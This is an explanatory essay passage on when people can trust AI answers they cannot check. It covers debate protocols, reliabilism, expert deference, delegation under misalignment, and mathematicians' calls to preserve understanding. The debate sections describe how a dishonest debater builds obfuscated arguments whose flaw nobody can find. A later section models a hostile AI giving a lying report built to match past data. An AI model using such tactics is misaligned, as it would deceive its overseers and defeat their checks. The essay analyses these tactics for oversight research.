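4. After ten halvings a single number is left. By now Alice has committed herself to saying, for instance, that the 731st number is 58. The judge looks it up, finds 51, and Bob wins.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, while adding the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true totals at every step, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked. So Alice does best by telling the truth from the start. The same method lets two debaters settle how many primes lie below some huge number, with a judge who only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

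The general theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has an efficient judge for whom best play in a debate of reasonable length leads to the right answer. It rests on the strong assumptions that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its rules and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so whenever Alice lies, Bob knows which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

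Irving and colleagues worry that a human judge who already believes a false statement may reject every argument against it. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one small inference full of terms the judge has never seen, and Irving and colleagues ask whether people can reliably judge such a step. A theorem about ideal judges cannot settle that question, though experiments with people can test it.

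Later theory makes the judge's job look smaller still. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In a computation made up of about a million simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate Bob means and three to check it. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it counts the bits without measuring how hard each one is to judge. In a debate about strategy, a single bit might be the answer to whether a rival government would keep its promise.

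### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win the dispute over the sum because he had added up the numbers. Suppose instead that the list is far too long for him to add, and he knows only that Alice's total is wrong, from some indirect test. If one entry is wrong, he can do no better than pick halves of the list at random. Even with 1,024 numbers, he would reach the wrong one in only one of 1,024 debates on average.

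In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happens in ordinary language too. In trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say, would support the false answer, and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is false. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this for many rounds. By the end, the argument probably includes several useful falsehoods, but the debater does not know which subclaims are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

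Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that the number has none, because there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but cannot say which without making progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest side could explain why factors are so much harder to find than a mistake in a short proof. They saw no similar solution for the physics arguments.

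An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every one of its many steps being right. The honest debater says that any given step is very probably fine, while the dishonest one insists that there is an error somewhere. A step the judge picks at random will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

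Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching, or sturdy enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws. When debaters have limited computing power, the questions that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to the class MA, which resembles NP except that the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error. Debate then loses most of its theoretical advantage over asking for a proof that can be checked directly. Barnes and Christiano also noted that experts seem justified in being 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence often rests on experience and concepts that the layperson lacks. If AI systems reach justified conclusions in the same way, a rule that accepts only checked answers will exclude many of those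 conclusions.

### Writing everything out

The simplest way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check each step, and the judge looks only at the one Bob disputes. This is the idea behind the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. An honest debater in either role needs only polynomial time and can win even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

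Human judges may disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice estimate how people would judge each step. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out. Alice estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in the omitted study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

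The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work, provided that small shifts in how people judge the separate steps cannot add up to a large shift in the conclusion. It need not be a small number, though. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step could take millions of ratings even in favourable cases. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

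The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and people must in principle be able to check the complete argument, given enough time. The protocol doesn't help if a system reached its conclusion by a route that nobody could write out in steps that people could check. The theorem also doesn't cover judges who are wrong about some kinds of question, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

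### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep debates short by no longer requiring Bob to find the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At each level, Alice gains if she has correctly predicted which way Bob's estimates are inconsistent, and she gains more if the inconsistency is larger. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

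Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the argument fails and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the error in the same way at the next level, his estimate will be off by about one point. She earns very little, because to show that Bob is badly wrong she would need to know where the error is.

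But Bob could treat a correct argument the same way. He could give each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true and reject the conclusion, and Alice would again find only small errors to point to. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if she can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times the largest chance that any subclaim is wrong, for some small number ρ. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a vote among studies. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. Five levels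 require about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

If the argument is not stable, the protocol tends to reject it. Alice's average reward still depends on how often her answers are right, so she cannot gain from obfuscation. But the protocol also rejects some conclusions that both debaters know are true. This can happen with mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step.

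The theorem shows that a Bob of modest size exists who can compete with any given Alice, but the proof's procedure for constructing him needs the right answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size also grows very fast with the number of subclaims at each level, and ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it.

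### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that real AI systems will meet the conditions for debate, which needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when a verifier can check work that relies on human judgement. Earlier researchers had shown that no method can do this for all such work. For example, if a conclusion depends on a million judgements all being right, the verifier has to check them all.

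Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the work is *robust*, meaning that its conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements. If a false conclusion would require at least 1% of them to be wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including a wrong one. The protocols also ensure that the prover asked the human judges the right questions. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. People can sometimes achieve it by asking several judges the same question and taking the majority answer.

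Robustness and stability are similar demands, and they suit a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence. Plans are often more fragile. A strategy for controlling a dangerous technology might fail because of one wrong assumption about one government, and a sample of 300 judgements could easily miss that assumption.

Most of this theory is also about training AI systems rather than checking each answer that people use. Once training is over, Irving and colleagues would have the debaters state their answers without debating them. Doubly-efficient debate keeps the second AI system after training but not the human judge, and people accept an answer if the second system raises no objection. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, and the judge may be unable to tell who is right in any one debate. A person who accepts an answer from a system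 trained in these ways relies on the training having worked. To check that particular answer, someone would still have to hold the debate and judge it.

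## The view that a source of proven reliability may be believed

A nurse who reads 39 degrees on a thermometer does not usually check it by another method, and she may not know how the sensor works. She believes the reading because thermometers of that make gave the right readings when people compared them with better instruments. People could believe AI systems on the same grounds, if they checked a system beforehand on many questions instead of checking each answer. They could then use diagnoses, forecasts and other answers that have no certificate.

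The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this idea a general form in 1979. According to his theory, process reliabilism, a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the person does not understand the process. One success does not show that a process is reliable, since it could be luck, but a reliable process can make some mistakes. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. After a good cup today, another is likely tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if the machine is bad and the first cup was luck.

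Suppose an AI system answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a person 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system will be right and the person wrong on 38% of the questions (0.95 × 0.4), while the person will be right and the system wrong on only 3% (0.05 × 0.6). So when the two disagree, the system is right about 93% of the time, and a person who regularly overruled it would mostly be replacing right answers with wrong ones.

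### Evidence that an opaque process is reliable

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys's claim that most simulations are essentially opaque to people, but they deny that this makes it unreasonable to believe the results. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

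Since nobody can inspect the whole computation, the evidence of reliability has to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek describe four sources:

- Verification and validation. Here verification has a narrow meaning, which is making sure that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation means comparing the results with measurements, to see whether they are accurate enough for the intended use.
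- Robustness analysis, which means finding out whether quite different models give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the simulation.
- Expert knowledge, which shapes the assumptions and the range of results that researchers will accept.

Their example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the country into a grid and modelled travel between its cells. The two gave closely matching times for the epidemic's peak. In the grid model, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill, which the researchers traced to its simpler representation of who meets whom.

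Goldman's original theory requires a process to be reliable, but does not require anyone to know that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a test of a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking that the test is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from random arrangements of people, and its results are worthless if the random number generator is faulty. But the reasons for trusting one test may depend on another test, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

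Durán and Formanek's four sources of reliability give less support to AI systems than to simulations. A climate program can be verified against the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has equations for a good diagnosis or research plan, so there is often nothing to verify an AI system against. Durán and Formanek write that expert knowledge is a weak source even for simulations, though climate scientists rely on it heavily because they have little data for validation. It is weaker still where an AI system's answers go beyond what the experts know. That leaves mainly validation on questions with known answers, and the system's history. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one domain can be unreliable in a very different one. How far this applies to AI work that nobody can check is an open question.

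### How a novice can choose between experts

A person may also have to decide which of two sources to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of their own against which to test the experts' claims. He thinks Hardwig was too pessimistic in describing a layman's trust in an expert as blind, since a novice who cannot judge the experts' reasons may still have evidence about which expert has the better ones. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the two (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

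In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) reports that Rico Hauswald has described the same problem for a person choosing between two AI systems. Most philosophers hold that a source gives testimony only if it intends to communicate, and Bell doubts that today's AI systems have intentions. He suggests treating them *as if* they were human witnesses, the way scientists use a model, and keeping track of where the comparison fails. The comparison fails in different places for Goldman's five kinds of evidence.

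A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Fluency is close to useless as a sign of knowledge in AI systems. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which users took fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even though it did not indicate whether the answer was right.

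**Agreement.** Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false should become 80% confident in it when the expert endorses it. If a second expert, equally reliable and independent of the first, also endorses it, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one believes, the novice should stay at 80%, and a thousand such followers would make no difference. Goldman proves that a follower who copies the first expert only some of the time also adds no support, as long as the follower is no more likely to copy when the first expert is right.

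Agreement between AI models with similar training may therefore add little evidence that an answer is correct. A second system adds more if it reaches the answer by a separate route, such as running its own experiment. It also adds some evidence if it examines the first system's reasons and would have rejected them if it had found a flaw.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic to the field. An AI system's closest equivalent is its test scores. Patients assume that a doctor who passed the examinations can also do the parts of the job that nobody examined, but that assumption is much less safe with AI systems.

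An expert's interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI developer that tests its own product has a similar interest in the result, so a record compiled by outsiders is better evidence. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice might ask share it too.

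**Track records** are the kind of evidence that carries over best to AI. A surgeon may need years to build up a few hundred cases, while an AI system can answer thousands of test questions in a day, and every copy of the same version can share the record. The record becomes less useful when the developer replaces that version with a new one. People also need to know the right answers, at the time or later, to score the record. Goldman points out that a novice may be able to check later whether an expert was right. For example, a novice who can't predict next week's river levels can see next week whether an expert predicted them correctly.

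*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, against Goldman, that when experts conflict, evidence of this sort won't reliably lead novices to a better justified judgement. This difficulty is serious when two experts have similar records, but less so when the records are long and far apart, as with the 95% and 60% in the example above, because comparing them then requires only counting.

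### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Once someone has found a source more reliable than themselves, they still have to decide what to do with their own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views. According to *preemption*, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the source's answer should replace the person's own reasons for and against it. According to the *total evidence* view, the answer is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, and the person should weigh it with the rest.

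The argument for preemption is that if a source is right far more often than its user, it will usually be right when they disagree, so mixing in the user's own judgement seems likely to lower accuracy. Lange adds that narrow AI systems don't get tired and can improve faster than a human expert, so the argument may be even more tempting when applied to them than to people.

Lange rejects preemption for three reasons. First, even a very good source can miss something that the person knows. Users may assume that an AI system with an excellent record has considered everything, even if nobody gave it the relevant fact. Second, preemption can trap people who have come to trust a bad source, since they have set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt it. A human expert who does not know enough may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI system may not. Third, a doctor who drops her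 own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons about the patient. This objection is strongest for systems that output only a verdict. Language models can also produce reasons, though these may not be what led to the answer.

Lange's own proposal is that a person should defer by default to an AI system that has earned authority on a subject, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

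1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A defender of preemption could accept the first three conditions, because they concern how far to trust the source rather than the question itself. The two views differ on the fourth. A doctor may know that her patient stopped taking a drug last week, and if this isn't in the records the AI system used, she would be foolish to ignore it. Lange suggests giving the system the new fact and asking again, which a defender of preemption could also welcome. But the fourth condition is hard to apply to an opaque system, because the user often cannot tell what information it used.

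Lange's conditions also require someone who can recognise recurring errors and mismatched domains. He sees this as an advantage of the proposal because it keeps experts practising their skills and gives people a reason other than ethics to keep control. He thinks few current systems meet the standard, though some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

In the 95% and 60% example, weighing the evidence never changes which answer a person should accept, because the AI system's answer is still more likely to be right even when the person disagrees. It does change how confident they should be. The system's answer is about 97% likely to be right when the person independently agrees with it, and about 93% likely when the person disagrees. Even this small difference can matter a great deal when mistakes are serious.

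### Accuracy and the cost of errors

Suppose a right answer is worth 1. A person working alone is right 60% of the time, and each error subtracts 1. The AI system is right 95% of the time, but each of its errors subtracts more, perhaps because nobody notices the error until other work depends on it.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected value per question |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, an error costs 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.20 |
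| AI system, an error costs 10 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 | 0.45 |
| AI system, an error costs 20 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 | −0.05 |
| AI system with a check, an error costs 20 | 0.95 − 0.025 × 20 − 0.1 | 0.35 |
| AI system, used only when a person agrees, an error costs 20 | 0.57 − 0.02 × 20 | 0.17 |

If each error by the AI system counts as a loss of 10, ten times the loss from an error by the person, relying on the system is still better than working alone. The advantage disappears at a loss of 15. At 20, relying on the system is worse than leaving the question unanswered.

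The check in the fourth row subtracts 0.1 per question and stops half of the errors, and each stopped error counts as 0. It makes reliance worthwhile again without proving that any answer is right. A check that misses half of the errors would be unacceptable as the only ground for believing an answer, but it is very useful when the source also has a good record.

In the last row, the person forms an independent opinion first and acts on the system's answer only if the two match. At these stakes, acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than about 95.2% likely to be right. The system's record alone puts the probability just below that threshold, and agreement from a person who is right only 60% of the time raises it above. This supports the total evidence view, as long as the person's mistakes are independent of the system's. If the person has seen the system's answer and gone along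 with it, the agreement adds no evidence, as with Goldman's followers.

This depends on knowing that the system is right 95% of the time. If the true figure were 90%, the arrangement with the check would lose 0.2 per question instead of gaining 0.35. The system with the check has to be right more than about 93.6% of the time to do better than the person working alone. A test in which it got 950 of 1,000 questions right would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, which is barely enough to show that it meets that threshold. The test questions would also have to resemble the ones people later ask.

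An average can also hide large differences between questions. If one question in ten is difficult, a system that is right on 99% of routine questions and only 59% of difficult ones is still right 95% of the time overall. With a correct answer scored as 1 and an error as −20, answering the difficult questions does more harm than answering the routine ones does good. If the system could mark the difficult questions and people left those unanswered, its value would rise from −0.05 to about 0.71 per question.

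Partly for this reason, Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not warrant reliance on a system. They set three necessary conditions. The system must make the limits of its competence clear when someone is about to rely on it, which they call epistemic humility. Users must be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and the system must treat them as people with relevant knowledge of their own. The second condition seems too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude some answers from opaque instruments whose records give people excellent reason to believe them. Koskinen goes further than Karnatak and colleagues and denies that a record can make up for the lack of someone to answer for the result.

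### Delegating every decision

Someone who asks an AI system one kind of question can estimate how often it errs and how much harm the errors do, but letting it make every decision requires a much stronger reason to trust it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, study how a person's opinions must relate to an expert's for such deference to make sense.

The obvious rule for deferring to an expert, adopting whatever probability the expert gives, fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning not certain that they deserve deference. Someone who learned exactly what a modest expert thinks, and that this is the opinion to defer to, would know something the expert still doubts, so they could not simply copy the expert's opinions. A popular weaker rule avoids this inconsistency but is too lax, because it allows a person to "defer" to someone they expect to be wrong.

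Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, called *total trust*. A person totally trusts an expert if, on learning that the expert expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person expects the same. In symbols, E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every number *t*, where E_π is the person's expectation and E is the expert's. For example, a person who learns that the expert expects a project to earn at least a million dollars must expect at least a million too. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person should prefer the expert's choice to their own in every possible decision if and only if they totally trust the expert. The condition is strict because it covers every quantity, so an expert who is excellent on medicine but whose forecasts of house prices are badly biased does not meet it.

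The theorem assumes that the expert wants what the person wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption. They consider a person, Alice, who is unsure of both the beliefs and the values of the agent she might delegate to. They prove that she should let the agent make every decision only if it would share every preference she had between actions after learning its beliefs and values, whatever those turned out to be. This comes close to requiring perfect alignment. The proof assumes that Alice and the agent both maximise expected value, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is wide. Real AI systems don't fit these assumptions neatly, but Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with real systems, because people understand their aims less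 well.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 50% likely and must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Her adviser always gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance. Alice is sure it will rain if the adviser says 60% and stay dry if the adviser says 40%, so she thinks the adviser is far too cautious. If the ticket is 50 cents, the adviser will buy it exactly when it is going to rain. At 90 cents the adviser will never buy, but neither would Alice on her own. At any price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding without the forecast. Yet after hearing "60%" she would want to buy at 90 cents and the adviser would not, so she can reasonably delegate these bets without agreeing with the adviser.

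Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the values the box does not contain, but he either overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, again with equal probability. If he decides for her, her average gain falls to about 1.92.

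An agent can also have wider *reach*, meaning access to choices that Alice lacks. Herrmann and colleagues give Alice three gambles, worth about 0.67 on average if she plays them well. They give Bob the same three and two better ones, worth 1.9 on average. Alice should delegate even if Bob charges her 1 each time. But wider reach can do harm. An AI system could use manipulation methods that Alice lacks, or enter negotiations with much higher stakes than any she would have entered herself.

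One of Herrmann and colleagues' examples is unconvincing. A box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice can pay a cautious adviser $50 to find out one value it does not contain and decide for her whether to open it. They conclude that Alice should accept. But the information is useful only if it rules out the $400 loss, which happens a quarter of the time, and even the best use of it is worth about $29 to her on average. She would do better to keep her $50 and leave the box closed. Their general point still holds, since a lower fee could make the deal worthwhile.

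### An AI system whose aims are unknown

A record of right answers is weaker evidence of reliability if a system might give right answers only where people can check them. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much influence a person should give an AI system that may be either helpful or hostile. In their model, a designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and treating no one is worth 0.

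Suppose the designer knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment. Without more information, the best policy is to treat nobody. The designer then gives the AI system an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, without knowing how it relates to need, and asks the system how common need is in each group. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this. The designer then treats that group and gains 0.4 per patient on average.

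In the worst case the facts are the same, but the system reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits everything the designer knows. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. Comparing the report with past data would not expose the lie, because the hostile system chose one that agrees with the data. A designer who considered only these two outcomes would need to think the good one more than 60% likely before using the system this way.

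The designer can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the system's report can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out only 1% of all patients, the other 99% cannot plausibly include enough people who need it to justify treating them all. At worst, the system can cause the designer to treat that 1% wrongly, and any benefit is limited to the same 1%. Letting the report affect more patients raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

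When closer to half of patients need treatment, a hostile system has more ways to lie, but a compromise is still possible. In the 40% example, the designer could use an attribute that picks out slightly less than 20% of patients. The remaining group would be too large for any believable report to justify treating everyone in it. The designer could gain or lose at most about 0.2, instead of gaining 0.4 or losing 0.6. Fudenberg and Liang call this compromise a "hedge point". They also consider a designer who can limit how informative the attributes are. If need is fairly rare and the designer is moderately worried about a hostile system, the best attributes are ones that can identify patients who definitely need treatment and leave everyone else in one group.

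This protection does not depend on judging the system's character correctly, so it is attractive when a record might be misleading. But it relies on the designer being able to treat one patient without treating the rest. A government that adopts an AI system's strategy for managing a dangerous technology usually cannot try the strategy on 1% of the country first.

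## The view that people must keep understanding and judging for themselves

An AI system could answer a question correctly, pass a sound check and have an excellent record without anyone knowing why the answer is right. Many mathematicians and some philosophers think that people would then be missing something they should not give up. Their four main reasons are that the purpose of research is understanding, that science depends on researchers who can answer for their claims, that citizens are entitled to reasons they can assess, and that AI tools can make researchers think they understand more than they do. These reasons support different limits on relying on AI, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

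### What understanding adds

Someone who has noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore 83 × 97, may see that 9,991 is 100² − 3², and therefore 97 × 103. Knowing only the factors of 8,051 does not help anyone factor 9,991.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people cannot separate useful answers from understanding, because those who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. They therefore cannot just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and skip the explanations. The "technical debt" in the title is a programming term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later.

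In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician gives the example of MRI scans. Patients used to lie still in the machine for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed that a computer could reconstruct the image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary, and scans became much shorter. The work drew on several areas of mathematics and began when someone asked whether all those measurements were needed. The mathematician believes that current AI models would not have come up with that question, but he cites no test of this.

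Cohn's argument gets weaker if AI systems learn to choose good questions, because people could then ask a system what to ask next. But choosing the questions is part of epistemic control, so people would be giving up some of their say over where research goes.

Others hold that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, whatever its uses. Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, reports in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that many mathematicians now say proofs were always a proxy for understanding. The worry is that a proof is a poor proxy if a machine can produce it without anyone understanding more.

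People also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for all higher powers. He looked at the gaps between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which always go up by 6. He found a similar pattern for higher powers. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them later.

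An AI proof of the theorem might have taken away his hope of solving a famous problem, which got him started, though it would not have stopped him from playing with cubes.

### People who can answer for their claims

Hardwig showed that scientists have to depend on work they cannot check. Koskinen agrees with philosophers who hold that this is acceptable only if scientists trust each other, rather than merely rely on each other. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. A person can betray someone's trust, as a colleague does by inventing data, while a thing that someone relies on, such as a thermometer, can only disappoint.

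Scientists avoid trusting each other blindly by training newcomers, reviewing papers and keeping records that let other experts check the work later. These controls also depend on trust, because someone has to believe that the reviewers read carefully and that the records are honest. Scientists must also trust their colleagues' value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases.

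On this account, scientists may use an instrument they do not understand if someone trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems do not meet this condition, because they are essentially opaque and cannot take responsibility. She considers three ways around the problem:

- Scientists could settle for reliability, or for a weaker notion of trust that covers machines.
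- They could treat AI systems as partial agents, which they rely on but do not trust.
- They could treat a person and an AI system as a single agent, with the person taking responsibility for the whole.

She argues that each of these conflicts with the usual account of trust in science. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of science that uses opaque AI. She does not conclude that scientists should stop using it.

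Someone who accepts Durán and Formanek's reliabilism could reply that the usual account is too demanding. Scientists want honest colleagues largely because dishonest ones produce false results, and tests can show how often an AI system produces false results. This reply works well for a system that classifies images, because researchers can test it on thousands of images whose contents they know. They can even measure its value judgements by counting false alarms and missed cases. But the reply is weak for a system that writes a research strategy, because nobody has the right answers to test it against, and the strategy may sacrifice things its readers care about without their noticing.

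### Reasons that citizens can assess

A benefits office that correctly refuses a claim can still wrong the claimant if nobody there can explain the refusal. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that government by algorithm can lack legitimacy even when its decisions are good. He models the argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to take part in public decisions and follow the reasons for them, and that algorithms can limit both. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work unless people gave up other things they value.

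Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, focuses on how citizens form their opinions. Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to form and revise their own beliefs. He argues that AI can weaken it by helping others manipulate people, by surrounding people with opinions like their own, and by making statistical predictions the default kind of knowledge. People may then lose confidence in their own judgment. His argument is philosophical, and whether people lose skill or confidence is an empirical question.

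Citizens already accept many decisions that few of them could explain, such as a central bank's choice of interest rates. But a legislature can summon and question the bank's governor, and ask other economists whether her reasons are good. It could question an AI system too, though the reasons the system gave might not be what led to its decision.

The argument from legitimacy matters most when a government imposes a decision on people who would refuse it if they could. It matters little in mathematics, because nobody needs the public's consent to accept a theorem.

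### Believing that one understands

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools can mislead scientists about how much they know. Scientists may think they can explain something when they can only predict it. They may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis, rather than only those that AI tools can test. They may also think the tools are neutral, although the tools reflect the viewpoints in their data and their developers' choices. If a whole field uses the same tools, its methods and questions could narrow without anyone noticing.

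Messeri and Crockett base this argument on what psychologists know about human thinking, and did not measure how often a false sense of understanding occurs. But it would be particularly harmful. A mathematician who wrongly thinks she understands a proof, unlike one who knows she doesn't, has no reason to ask for help or avoid building on it.

A student can test whether she has understood an explanation by trying a new case. She might find an explanation of why 8,051 is 83 × 97 clear and still have no idea how to factor 9,991.

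### What mathematicians have asked for

In mathematics, people can often establish that an answer is right while understanding very little of why, so it is a good field in which to ask whether a correct answer is missing anything. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others discussed the use of machines in research at a conference in Leiden in September 2025. A smaller working group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It lists values the group wants to preserve. Proofs should give both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. Named people should take responsibility for results, and others should be able to check the arguments without a company's private knowledge or equipment.

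They say that AI threatens these values in several ways. It can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Even a computer-checked proof can mislead, if someone has translated a mathematical idea into code incorrectly. Companies announce results in press releases, sometimes without a paper. Mathematicians may start choosing problems because AI can solve them, and the field could permanently lose some of its broader understanding. Their main requests are these:

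- Authors should disclose the AI tools they use, make an effort to credit earlier work, and take sole responsibility for whether the results are correct.
- Professional organisations should hold automated results to standards that fit the risks. These might include human descriptions of the central arguments, and formal verification where appropriate.
- Mathematicians should go on publishing results in peer-reviewed venues.
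- Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing, and funders should support laboratories that are independent of it.

The *Leiden Declaration* asks mathematicians to consider which AI tools to use, if any, and whether preserving these values is worth a delay in getting results.

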